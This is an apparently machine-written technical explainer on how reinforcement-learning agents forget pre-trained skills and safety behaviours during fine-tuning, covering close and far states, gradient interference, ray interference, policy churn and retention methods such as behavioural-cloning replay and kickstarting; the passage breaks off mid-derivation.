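# Forgetting on unvisited states in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, and how agents retain skills and safety

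## What does it mean for a fine-tuned agent to forget a skill?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in some environment, by rewarding it for the results of its actions. Training from scratch is slow and expensive, so engineers often take an agent that already has some training and train it further on a new task. This second stage is called fine-tuning, and the agent's rule for choosing actions just before fine-tuning begins is called the pre-trained policy. During fine-tuning the agent learns from its own attempts, and the early attempts reach only some of the situations in the task. Its behaviour in the other situations can get worse, even where the earlier training had made it competent or safe.

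This decay may slow learning of the new task, because the agent loses skills it would have needed later on. It may also destroy performance or safety on old tasks, whether or not the new task calls for them. These effects are easy to confuse, but an agent can suffer one without the other, so evidence about the first is of little use in judging the second.

### A robot and a drawer

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with a robot arm that can pick up a cylinder and put it down somewhere else. In the new task, the cylinder is in a closed drawer, and the arm has never learned to open drawers.

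At each moment the arm is in some *state*: the angles of its joints, how far out the drawer is, where the cylinder lies. It takes an *action*, here a command to its motors, and the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, which is a number. The designer might grant a little reward for each centimetre the drawer slides out and a lot for putting the cylinder in place. The *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of all rewards to come, in which a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less:

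$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

A *value function* predicts this return. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ if the arm goes on following policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same prediction for an arm that takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards, and it obeys a step-by-step rule, where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action:

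$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right]$$

The value of a state depends on what the agent can do from there. An open drawer is much more valuable to an arm that can grasp the cylinder than to one that cannot, so if the arm's grasping skill decays, the value of opening the drawer falls too.

Many agents use an *actor-critic* design. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a value function whose estimates are used to update the actor. Either part can go wrong during fine-tuning.

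Algorithms also differ in which attempts they learn from. An *on-policy* algorithm updates the policy with attempts that the current policy has just made, then discards them. An *off-policy* algorithm can also learn from attempts by older policies or other agents, which it keeps in a store called a *replay buffer*. If the arm spends a day tugging at the handle, an on-policy algorithm trains it that day only on those tugs. An off-policy algorithm does the same unless somebody has put the old recordings of successful grasps into its buffer.

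The arm's policy is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers (its parameters), and the same parameters produce the action probabilities in every state. An update that improves how the arm pulls on the handle therefore also changes, by a little or a lot, what the arm would do with a cylinder in front of it. This side effect is called *interference*. A table with a separate row for each state would avoid it, since changing one row would leave the others alone, but there are far too many states for a table.

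To state how far a policy has moved, researchers mostly use the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Suppose the pre-trained policy $p$ closes the gripper around the cylinder with probability 0.9 and does something else with probability 0.1, and that after fine-tuning the new policy $q$ does each half the time. The divergence is then about 0.37 with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies agree, and swapping $p$ and $q$ generally gives a different number. This value compares the policies in a single state. To compare them as a whole, we average the divergence over a chosen set of states, and if the drawer is shut in all of them, the average won't reflect changes in the grasp.

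### Why the training data shift

Fine-tuning is routine in supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed set of examples with correct answers. The trainer shuffles the examples, so each kind is equally likely to appear at any step. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed. If an update for one kind of example damages the network's answers to another, the second kind soon reappears and training can correct the error. Wołczyk and colleagues describe the conventional view that anyone who works with such data and cares only about the new task can ignore forgetting.

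The arm has no such protection, because its policy determines what data it gets. It cannot open the drawer, so it may never have a cylinder within reach in its first thousand attempts. The task and the reward stay the same throughout training, but the data change because a better policy visits different states. *Foundations for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Byravan and colleagues, 2023), a survey, gives this as one reason why reusing earlier training matters so much in reinforcement learning. Earlier training affects the agent's starting point and also, by guiding its exploration, the data it will train on later. A good pre-trained policy leads the arm to useful experience early, but a policy that fails at a necessary step keeps the arm from reaching later states where it would perform well.

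The contrast with supervised learning may be one of degree. Wołczyk and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that something similar could happen in supervised learning, because a language model learns simple grammar long before advanced skills, even though its data come from a fixed source.

### Close and far states

Wołczyk and colleagues divide the states of the new task in two. Close states are those the agent reaches easily from the start and visits often. Far states are those it reaches only after it has learned something on the close ones. For the arm, the close states are those with the drawer shut, and the far states are those with the drawer open and the cylinder in reach. "Far" refers to how much the agent must learn first, so a state can be far even if the cylinder is ten centimetres from the gripper all along. Wołczyk and colleagues use the term *forgetting of pre-trained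 capabilities* for when a policy that was good on far states loses that ability through interference while the agent trains on close ones.

This forgetting commonly happens in two ways. One is the *state coverage gap*, where the pre-trained policy is good on the far states but was never trained on the close states that lead to them. The arm and the drawer are an example. In the run that Wołczyk and colleagues show, the arm quickly lost its ability to handle objects, before it had learned to open the drawer, and then struggled to regain that ability.

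The *imperfect cloning gap* can arise even when a policy has been trained on the whole task. Suppose the arm has learned to open the drawer and move the cylinder by copying recordings of an expert program, a method known as behavioural cloning. The copy is decent at every part of the task but still makes mistakes. If opening the drawer takes forty steps, and at each step the copy has a 5 per cent chance of a slip from which it cannot recover, it reaches the cylinder in about 13 per cent of attempts (0.95 to the fortieth power), while the expert would reach it nearly every time. Most of the fine-tuning data then come from the closed drawer, and while the updates repair small faults there, the grasp can deteriorate. Wołczyk and colleagues add that a slight change in the reward between pre-training and fine-tuning can create the same imbalance, as can pre-training on a fixed set of recordings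 in general.

The choice of *retention method*, any addition to fine-tuning intended to preserve earlier behaviour, depends on whether the agent has a coverage gap or a cloning gap. With a coverage gap, the old policy is no use on close states, so the arm must be free to change its behaviour there. Holding the arm near the old policy does little harm if the gap is a cloning gap, because that policy is nearly right on close states too.

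The split between close and far states is an idealisation, and Wołczyk and colleagues say only that states can "approximately" be divided this way. A half-open drawer does not clearly belong to either group. The arm may reach a far state on the first day by lucky exploration, and a far state becomes close once the arm has learned the way to it. Some environments have no fixed order. In the dungeon game NetHack, which Wołczyk and colleagues use as a test, the player can turn back or branch off into other parts of the dungeon. The researchers also concede that in some environments it may be hard to say on which states the old policy should be protected. "Close" and "far" are best treated as a guide to where to look for damage.

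### Three things called forgetting

Researchers use the word "forgetting" for at least three different events, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

Suppose the arm's success rate falls in the first hours of fine-tuning and then climbs back. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) call such an early drop "unlearning" in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*. They think it may be unavoidable in general, because when rewards are rare, a minor change in one action can produce a huge change in the return. They care about whether the agent recovers quickly by using what it learned in pre-training.

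They reserve "forgetting" for a worse case, in which early fine-tuning damages the pre-trained starting point so badly that restoring it with further reinforcement learning is "nearly impossible". The boundary is soft, because what counts as nearly impossible depends on how long one is willing to train. Wołczyk and colleagues use the word differently. They apply it to skills lost on far states, which are hard to recover but sometimes return after long training. Even then, the success rate can recover without the original skill coming back. When they examined a skill that had returned, they found that the agent had learned a different way of doing the job, so the skill had been trained twice.

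The third usage concerns old tasks that nobody trains on any more. If the owner now trains the arm only to open drawers, it may lose the ability to grasp and will not regain it, because no reward in the new task depends on grasping. Most work on language models uses "forgetting" in this sense. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares how much of its earlier abilities a model keeps under two kinds of training that do equally well on the new task, and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compares a model's gain on the target task with its drop on other tasks. Safety behavior can be forgotten in this way too. If the arm once learned to stop when a hand enters its workspace, and no hand appears during the drawer training, a perfect score on drawers is no evidence that it will still stop.

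### Two standards of success

These usages come from two research fields with different aims. *Continual learning* studies systems that learn a series of tasks and should stay good at all of them. Its main concern is *catastrophic forgetting*, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023) describes as a large loss of ability on old data that generally follows adaptation to new data. A network that changes readily learns fast but overwrites what it knew, so limiting change to preserve old knowledge also slows new learning. Researchers call this trade-off the stability–plasticity dilemma.

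In *transfer learning*, earlier training matters only for what it contributes to the new task. Wulfmeier and colleagues list three measures: how well the agent does before any further training, how much new data it needs to reach a given level, and how well it does in the end. By this standard, losing the ability to grasp doesn't matter if the new task never requires it. Forgetting can even help, since an agent that stays close to a mediocre old policy may never improve on it.

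Wołczyk and colleagues argue that forgetting can badly damage transfer even when only the new task matters and that task never changes. They are disputing a long-standing view that forgetting is not a concern for transfer learning, and they cite Wulfmeier and colleagues, who write that transfer is "not explicitly concerned" with catastrophic forgetting and other difficulties of repeated learning. That passage is milder than the view they attribute to it, since it sets forgetting aside without calling it harmless. Their objection still stands, because the drawer task requires the grasp. An agent that loses the grasp on the way to the drawer has lost the benefit of its pre-training, even when judged only on the new task.

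The usual measures can miss the loss of a skill while it happens. Before fine-tuning, the arm's success rate on the whole drawer task is zero, however well it grasps. A week later the rate may still be zero, even though the arm has lost its grasping skill. Detecting the loss requires placing the arm in front of an open drawer at intervals and testing the grasp by itself. Wołczyk and colleagues ran checks of this kind, starting some test episodes at points that an agent ordinarily reaches only deep into a game.

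### Where the idea came from

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) contains an early and clear statement of the problem, though forgetting is a small part of the paper. Baker and colleagues trained a network to imitate human Minecraft players from videos, then fine-tuned it to make a diamond pickaxe, which requires a long chain of intermediate items. They warned that "previously learned skills can be lost before their value is realized". The videos included players smelting iron, for example, so the network might have been able to smelt it too, but only after completing the many steps that come first. The researchers therefore added a penalty on the KL divergence from the pre-trained policy. Without the penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes, and the agent obtained only items from the start of the chain, such as logs and planks. Baker and colleagues inferred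 from the stall that forgetting was the likely cause.

The following year, two papers at the Reincarnating RL workshop studied the problem directly. The workshop's *Call for Papers* scheduled it for 5 May 2023 and gave its topic as the reuse of earlier computation in reinforcement learning. In *On The Role of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning Reinforcement Learning Models*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues argued that fine-tuning is inherently prone to catastrophic forgetting on compositional tasks, where an agent may reach parts of the environment only after long training. They gave examples from a grid world and simulated robots, and reduced the forgetting with continual learning methods. *Learning to Modulate pre-trained Models in RL* addressed the other standard of success, which is adapting an agent to new tasks while keeping its performance on the tasks it was pre-trained on.

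The 2024 paper, from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), extended the argument to NetHack and to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with rare rewards. It considered the imperfect cloning gap as well as the state coverage gap, so the claim no longer depended on a task whose first half was entirely unfamiliar to the agent. It also tested directly whether the old skills on far states had decayed, whereas Baker and colleagues had inferred this from stalled progress.

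The same concern has since appeared in work on large robot models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that a policy may lose its earlier behaviours before reinforcement learning has recovered them, and calls this a central failure mode of such fine-tuning. The paper emphasises that the reward is narrow compared with everything the model could do before. This concern is broader than the one about the drawer, because a narrow reward can erode skills that the new task will never need.

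## Why does training on some states change behaviour on others?

The same parameters control how the robot arm pulls the handle and how it grasps the cylinder, so a training step that improves the pull can also change the grasp. For small steps, we can calculate by how much.

### An inner product of gradients

Let $f(A)$ be some output of the network in state $A$, such as its preference for one action over another. The gradient $\nabla f(A)$ lists, for every parameter, how much $f(A)$ would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Training on state $A$ moves the parameters along this list by $\eta\, g_A \nabla f(A)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_A$ is a number that is positive if the output should go up and negative if it should go down. The output in another state $B$ then changes by approximately

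$$\Delta f(B) \approx \eta\, g_A\, \nabla f(B)^{\top} \nabla f(A)$$

The last part is an inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If no parameter affects the outputs at both states, the inner product is zero and the output at state $B$ doesn't change. If the same parameters affect both outputs in the same direction, raising one output raises the other too.

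*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) derives the rule for value functions, where $g_A$ is the gap between the predicted value and its training target. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) derives a version for language models, where $f$ is the log-probability of an answer and $g_A$ is its advantage (how much better it scored than expected).

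A large inner product is why a robot arm that learns to pull one handle can also pull a similar one. It is harmful when the two states need opposite changes.

The rule is a first-order approximation whose error grows with the square of the step size, and the gradients change as training continues. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), which studies language models trained on mathematics problems, found that a linearised approximation began to break down under prolonged training. The rule is therefore better at explaining a single update than at predicting the combined effect of many.

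### A problem with two states

An appendix by Wołczyk and colleagues reduces forgetting to a problem with two states and a single parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The agent starts in state $s_0$. With probability $\theta$ it moves to $s_1$ and earns a reward of 1, and otherwise it stays put and earns $r_0$. In $s_1$ it stays with probability $f_\theta$, earning 1 each time, and otherwise it falls back to $s_0$ and earns $r_1$. Since $\theta$ controls behaviour in both states, any change made for the sake of $s_0$ also changes what happens in $s_1$. The value of the first state is

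$$v_0(\theta) = \frac{\theta\,[\,1+\gamma r_1(1-f_\theta)\,] + (1-\theta)\,r_0\,(1-\gamma f_\theta)}{(1-\gamma)\,[\,1+\gamma(\theta-f_\theta)\,]}$$

The state coverage gap example uses $\gamma = 0.9$, $r_0 = 0$, $r_1 = -1$ and $f_\theta = 2|\theta - 0.5|$. The pre-trained policy has $\theta = 0$. It never leaves $s_0$, but if it starts in $s_1$, it stays there forever because $f_0 = 1$. The best policy has $\theta = 1$, which moves to $s_1$ at once and stays there, for a value of 10. Both policies behave identically in $s_1$, so the best policy keeps the old skill.

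Fine-tuning follows the gradient of $v_0$ upwards from $\theta = 0$. Below $\theta = 0.5$ we have $f_\theta = 1 - 2\theta$, and the formula becomes

$$v_0(\theta) = \frac{10\,(\theta - 1.8\,\theta^2)}{0.1 + 2.7\,\theta}$$

Its slope is zero where

$$4.86\,\theta^2 + 0.36\,\theta - 0.1 = 0$$

The ascent stops at the positive solution, $\theta = 1/9$. The value of the first state there is $20/9$, or about 2.22, compared with 10 at $\theta = 1$. The probability of staying in $s_1$ has fallen from 1 to $7/9$, and the value of $s_1$ from 10 to 3.33.

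The agent cannot escape by small steps because the value drops before it recovers. At $\theta = 0.5$, the agent leaves $s_1$ as soon as it arrives, and the value is only about 0.34. The value does not get back above 2.22 until $\theta$ exceeds about 0.68. This trap comes entirely from the link between the two states. If we hold $f_\theta$ at 1, so that learning in $s_0$ no longer affects $s_1$, the value becomes $10\theta/(0.1 + 0.9\theta)$, which rises all the way to 10.

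The first step shows why ordinary training offers no protection. At $\theta = 0$ the agent never reaches $s_1$, so the value of $s_0$ is zero whatever $f$ is, and making $f$ worse does not lower it. The calculation uses the exact gradient, so sampling noise plays no part. Wołczyk and colleagues chose $f_\theta$ to have a dip in the middle, so the example proves that such a trap can exist but does not show how often real networks contain one.

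Their second variant represents the imperfect cloning gap, with $r_0 = 0.99$ and $r_1 = 0$. Now $f_\theta$ declines slowly from 1 to 0.95 as $\theta$ goes from 0 to 0.975, then rises back to 1 at $\theta = 1$. The best policy is again $\theta = 1$, with a value of 10. A slightly imperfect clone at $\theta = 0.95$ is on the other side of the dip from this optimum, so gradient ascent moves it away from the optimum to a local maximum near $\theta = 0.08$, where the value is 9.93.

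In this variant, the agent ends up less than 1 per cent short of the optimum, because waiting in $s_0$ gives almost as much reward as being in $s_1$. Its value has risen from about 9.58 at the start of fine-tuning, but its probability of moving to $s_1$ at each step has fallen from 95 per cent to 8 per cent. Once in $s_1$, it still stays with probability 0.996. The variant shows that a small copying error can send training towards a quite different policy, but it is a much weaker example of a large loss than the first one.

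(The appendix's running text swaps the two formulas for $f_\theta$. Its figure captions pair them correctly: substituting the captions' formulas into $v_0$ gives the reported maxima.)

### Fetching an apple

In the two-state problem the interference is built into the formula, but Wołczyk and colleagues also give an example, *AppleRetrieval*, in which it arises from ordinary learning. An agent on a line starts at home, at position 0. In phase 1 it must walk right to an apple at position $M$, and in phase 2 it must walk left back home. The reward is 1 for each step in the correct direction and $-1$ for each step in the wrong direction. Episodes last at most 100 steps.

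The agent observes a single number, which is $-c$ in phase 1 and $c$ in phase 2. It goes right with probability $\sigma(w \cdot o + b)$, where $o$ is the observation, $w$ and $b$ are the agent's two parameters, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When $w \cdot o + b$, called the logit, is positive, the agent is more likely than not to go right. The agent trains on phase 2 alone and then on the whole task. It uses REINFORCE, a basic on-policy algorithm that makes actions more probable in proportion to the return that followed them.

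The paper reports experiments with this model. The following derivation is not in the paper, but it needs nothing beyond the model. In phase 1 the logit is $-cw + b$, so its gradient with respect to $(w, b)$ is $(-c, 1)$. In phase 2 the logit is $cw + b$, with gradient $(c, 1)$. An update towards "right" in phase 1 changes the parameters by some positive amount $k$ times $(-c, 1)$, and the two logits then move by

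$$\Delta_{\text{phase 1}} = k\,(1 + c^2), \qquad \Delta_{\text{phase 2}} = k\,(1 - c^2)$$

The second expression is the inner product from the general rule. When $c$ is below 1, the inner product is positive, so learning to go right towards the apple also makes the agent more likely to go right on the way home, which is the wrong direction. When $c = 1$, the phases do not affect each other. When $c$ is above 1, practice in phase 1 improves performance in phase 2.

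For example, suppose pre-training started with both parameters at zero and continued until the agent chose left in phase 2 with probability 0.98 (a logit of $-4$). With $c = 0.1$, the observations hardly differ, so the agent initially goes left in phase 1 as well. By the time training has raised the probability of going right in phase 1 to 0.5, the probability of going left in phase 2 has dropped to about 0.54. With $c = 0.5$, it would still be about 0.93 at the same point.

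This agrees with the experiments, in which smaller values of $c$ led to more forgetting and lower overall success when the apple was 30 places away. Wołczyk and colleagues explain the result through the bias $b$, which affects both phases in the same way. When $c$ is small, pre-training stores the skill mostly in $b$ rather than $w$, and changing $b$ for phase 1 then overwrites it. The derivation shows the same effect, since pre-training from zero makes $b$ larger than $w$ by a factor of $1/c$.

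Forgetting also grew with the distance $M$, although $M$ appears in neither expression above. Wołczyk and colleagues attribute this to a lower chance of reaching phase 2 early in training. An agent that steps left and right at random typically drifts about ten places in a hundred steps, so it will seldom reach an apple thirty places away. Each phase-1 update does the same damage at any distance, but a greater distance allows many more of these updates before the first phase-2 update can repair any of it.

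### The feedback loop

The two examples differ in what happens once the agent does reach a far state. Each visit gives training a chance to repair the behaviour there. Let $p$ be the share of training states that are far, $h$ the average harm from an update on a close state, and $k$ the average repair from an update on a far one. The skill roughly holds its level if

$$p\,k > (1-p)\,h$$

If one repair makes up for twenty harmful updates, about 5 per cent of the agent's data needs to come from far states. Early in fine-tuning $p$ may be zero, and then even a very small $h$ adds up because there are no repairs to offset it.

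The share $p$ also depends on the agent's behaviour. As the arm gets worse at grasping, opening the drawer becomes less valuable, so the arm learns to open it less often and has fewer chances to relearn the grasp. Within the far region, an agent that fails at the first step does not reach the states that follow, so it does not practise the skills needed there either. In an actor-critic agent, the value function can also become inaccurate once the old data are gone, which makes the fall in reward look larger than it is.

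This loop does not always continue until the skill is gone. In the two-state problem, it settles at a poor compromise. In AppleRetrieval, phase 1 gives reward at every step, so the agent keeps improving there even if it does badly in phase 2. If it then starts reaching the apple, it can begin to relearn phase 2. The worst case is a task whose close states give little reward themselves, because losing the skill also removes the agent's reason to get past them.

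### Ray interference

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, analysed a closely related loop in agents that learn from scratch. They studied objectives that sum several components, such as success in different rooms of a game. They found that learning can stall on long plateaus when improving one component harms another and the agent also learns slowly about components it performs badly on.

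Their smallest example has two situations and two actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in the first situation, action 2 earns it in the second, and everything else earns nothing. The policy has separate parameters for each situation, plus one shared parameter that favours one action over the other everywhere. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the probabilities of acting correctly in the two situations, their gradients are

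$$\nabla J_1 = J_1(1-J_1)\,(1, 0, 1), \qquad \nabla J_2 = J_2(1-J_2)\,(0, 1, -1)$$

The third entry belongs to the shared parameter, where the two gradients have opposite signs. Schaul and colleagues measure interference by the cosine of the angle between gradients, which runs from $-1$ for complete conflict to 1 for complete agreement. Here the cosine is $-1/2$ everywhere, so one shared parameter is enough to make the two situations conflict throughout training.

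Each gradient includes the factor $J(1-J)$. The $J$ appears because the agent generates its own data, so an agent that rarely picks the right action rarely gets a reward to learn from. If $J_1$ is 0.5 and $J_2$ is 0.1, the paper's equations give a rate of change of about $+0.10$ for the first situation and $-0.006$ for the second. The agent gets worse in the second situation, even though it encounters both equally often and the objective counts them equally.

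In supervised learning a teacher supplies the correct action each time, and the factor $J$ disappears. At the same point, with the same cosine of $-1/2$, the rates are about $+0.03$ and $+0.12$, so the weaker skill improves faster. Schaul and colleagues show that this version has no plateaus. The comparison explains the difference between the two kinds of training more precisely than a general appeal to shifting data. The gradients conflict equally in both, but the network gets a strong correction on whatever it does badly in supervised learning and may get hardly any in reinforcement learning.

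In simulations that began with poor performance, about 20 per cent of on-policy runs hit a plateau where progress almost stopped. With eight situations that all interfered with one another, later plateaus took exponentially longer to overcome than earlier ones. Slow plateaus were more likely when the agent started out good at one part of the task and bad at another. This is worrying for fine-tuning because an agent with a state coverage gap starts out this way.

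The result does not carry over directly to fine-tuning. The toy problem presents every situation equally often, and the component that learns first dominates. In fine-tuning, the skill that is strong at the start may belong to far states the agent never sees, in which case its strength gives it no advantage. Schaul and colleagues expect performance and data to be more tightly linked in full reinforcement learning, where an agent spends most of its time where it already finds reward.

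They also found a simple way to weaken that link. If the agent takes random actions 10 per cent of the time and learns off-policy from the results, even a very poor policy occasionally earns a reward, which removes the cause of the plateau. This works with two actions, but random actions are unlikely to take a robot arm through the forty correct steps of a drawer task.

### Interference inside a single game

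Schaul and colleagues suspected that plateaus in Atari video games came from interference between skills. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues tested this in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020) by splitting each game between two networks. They trained an agent until its score stopped rising, copied its network, and trained the copy only on play from the point where the first agent had got stuck. Because the two networks shared no parameters after the split, learning the later part of the game could not damage what the first network had learned about the earlier part.

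In Montezuma's Revenge, the first agent stalled at 6,600 points, and the copy reached as many as 14,500. Across the full set of Atari games, the median improvement was 25 per cent for an agent called Rainbow and 17 per cent for the simpler deep Q-network, or DQN. Both agents learn a value function and choose the action with the highest value. Training the original Rainbow agent for twice as long gained only 3.3 per cent, and doing so with a network twice the size gained 7.4 per cent.

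Fedus and colleagues conclude that interference caused the plateaus. They note that the stuck agent's replay buffer already contained experience from beyond the plateau, so the agent was not simply failing to explore. But the copy began every episode at the frontier and got far more practice there, so the scores alone cannot separate the effect of that extra practice from the effect of removing interference.

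In a second, more direct experiment, Fedus and colleagues divided games into segments by score, trained the network on one segment, and measured the error of its value predictions in all the others. They held the training targets fixed, so any increase in error came from the update itself. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased the error in all the others. Breakout, a game of bouncing a ball against bricks, also showed interference, and training on later segments increased the error in earlier ones more than the reverse.

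In Pong, by contrast, training on one segment usually reduced errors on all the others too. Qbert mostly showed the same pattern, but errors rose on its opening segment. In both games the copied agent had made no significant further progress. A game's segments may be similar enough for shared parameters to help, and the same network design can either reduce or increase errors on other segments.

These Atari agents had no pre-training, and they could not learn the later part of the game without damaging the skills that had brought them there. The drawer task has the opposite problem, because the arm loses the later skill while it learns the earlier one. The interference is the same, but the Atari agent keeps passing through the early states, so any damage there soon shows in its score.

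### Churn

Interference between segments builds up over many updates, but even a single update changes more than many practitioners expect. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) counted how often the highest-valued action changed from one update to the next. In a typical DQN run on Atari, a single update computed on just 32 recorded steps changed it in about 10 per cent of all states. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, the median answer was 1,000.

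Most of this churn does not improve the policy. In Pong, the preferred action still changed in about 5 per cent of states per update when the agent was already playing about as well as possible. Schaul and colleagues tested possible causes by removing them. Churn persisted when they held the data fixed and when they replaced the moving value targets with returns the agent had actually received. It fell dramatically only when they trained a linear function instead of a deep network. AppleRetrieval shows that linear models can also suffer from interference, but the size of the effect in Atari seems to depend on network depth.

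Churn becomes forgetting only if the changes last. Schaul and colleagues measured churn on states from the agent's replay buffer, where a preference that flips in one update can flip back in the next. If a preference flips in a state far from those in the buffer, the agent has no data there to correct it. The researchers also found less churn with an algorithm that widens the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions, which suggests that a strong preference is harder to change. Some churn is useful because it leads the agent to try more actions. In many games the agent learned well without deliberate random actions, but its performance often collapsed when the researchers removed both the random actions and the churn.

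Tang and Berseth focus more on the damage. They describe a cycle in actor-critic agents in which an unintended change in the value function alters the direction of policy improvement, an unintended change in the policy alters the values the critic learns, and each error distorts the next update. Their remedy, CHAIN, trains on one batch of data while penalising changes in the network's outputs on a second. It reduced churn and improved learning on several standard benchmarks. For an agent in fine-tuning, however, the choice of the second batch is decisive, because a batch drawn from recent experience contains no far states either.

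Churn may also get worse with time. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that learn one task after another and gradually lose the ability to learn new ones. During training, churn increased while the rank of the neural tangent kernel fell. This kernel is the matrix of inner products between the gradients for every pair of inputs, and its rank is the number of independent directions it contains. As the rank falls, the gradients for different inputs point in fewer distinct directions, so by the rule above, an update for one input is harder to confine to that input. Reducing churn helped to prevent the loss of rank.

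Later work builds on this account. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* proposes network layers that combine a path that learns with a fixed path that has no parameters to overwrite. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) uses the rate at which the policy's actions change to gauge how unstable learning is at a given moment, without trying to remove churn. This gauge needs only the network's outputs before and after an update, not gradients, so in principle one could also apply it to a stored set of far states.

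### Competition between problems in language models

Interference occurs even when a language model trains on mathematics problems, where the trainer supplies every problem and the model does not have to do anything to reach the next one. Nguyen and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters with rewards for correct answers. During training, they measured how likely the models were to produce correct solutions that the original models had written to other problems. That probability fell further as training went on. The models got better at answering on the first try, but after about 300 steps they solved fewer problems within 256 tries than before training.

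An old solution may become less probable only because the model is now more likely to write it another way, so the drop in success within 256 tries is stronger evidence of lost ability. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the two measures correlate strongly across checkpoints. This fits their claim that interference causes the drop but does not establish it, because a general narrowing of the model's answers could lower both measures.

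*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) shows how a problem can be in every training batch and still provide no protection against the effects of training on other problems. The training algorithm samples several attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward with the average. If every attempt fails, all the differences are zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update, while the easy problems in the batch still change the parameters. A model trained on a mix of 256 easy and 256 hard problems made faster early progress on the hard set but levelled off lower than a model trained on the hard problems alone.

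A repeat of the test used only two problems. When the hard problem was paired with an unrelated easy one, the model quickly succeeded on the easy problem but stagnated on the hard one. A closely related easy problem did less damage, but the model still needed many more steps than when it trained on the hard problem alone. Visiting a far state during fine-tuning is therefore not enough for an agent to repair a skill there, because an algorithm of this type has nothing to learn from if the agent always fails and gets the same reward.

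In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, models trained on hard problems gradually forgot easy ones, while the range of problems they could solve in several attempts grew. Which skills decay therefore depends less on their difficulty than on which problems currently produce updates. The paper also warns that losses on problems the model could already solve may mask its gains on hard ones, so an average score can hide both changes.

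## How do the knowledge-retention methods work?

While the robot arm is still struggling with a closed drawer, nothing in its reward depends on the grasp. A retention method has to put the grasp back into training somehow, and most do it by adding a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{keep}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $L_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. Wołczyk and colleagues tested three such penalties: replay by behavioural cloning, kickstarting and elastic weight consolidation (EWC). They also tested episodic memory, which changes the training data but not the loss.

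### Replay by behavioural cloning

Before fine-tuning begins, the engineer collects states from the pre-training and records the probability that the pre-trained policy $\pi_*$ gives to each action there. For the arm, these are states with a cylinder in reach. Each update then draws a batch from this store $\mathcal{B}$ and penalises the current policy for departing from the record:

$$L_{\mathrm{BC}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{B}}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

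The arm therefore rehearses the grasp at every update, even if it has never opened the drawer. The method must store the states and the recorded probabilities, but it does not need the old network after recording them. Each update also runs one extra batch through the current network.

In their robot experiments, Wołczyk and colleagues stored 10,000 samples. In NetHack, they used about 8,000 games played by AutoAscend, the rule-based program that the pre-trained policy had learned to imitate. AutoAscend gets much deeper into the dungeon than the pre-trained policy does, so its games covered far states that the policy rarely reached.

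The order of the two policies in the divergence matters. Suppose the old policy closes the gripper with probability 0.9. As the new policy's probability of closing it falls towards zero, the penalty above grows without limit. With the policies swapped, the penalty would level off at $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, and a large enough reward elsewhere could outweigh it. Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) chose the same order in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* because it keeps the new policy from ruling out any action that the old one used.

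### Kickstarting

Kickstarting uses the same divergence, but computes it on the states that the agent is visiting now:

$$L_{\mathrm{KS}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_\theta}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

Kickstarting requires no old data. The training program keeps a frozen copy of the pre-trained network in memory and runs it on every new batch to compute the old policy's action probabilities. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues, 2018) introduced the original version, which uses the cross-entropy between the two policies. This cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus a term that depends only on the old policy, so both give the same gradient.

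As long as the drawer stays shut, kickstarting gives the grasp no direct protection, since the penalty covers only states with a shut drawer. It also holds back learning on those states if the old policy was bad there. Take a close state with two actions, pulling the handle (right) and pushing it (wrong). The pre-trained policy pulls with probability 0.05, and the improved policy pulls with probability 0.95. The kickstarting penalty for the improved policy is

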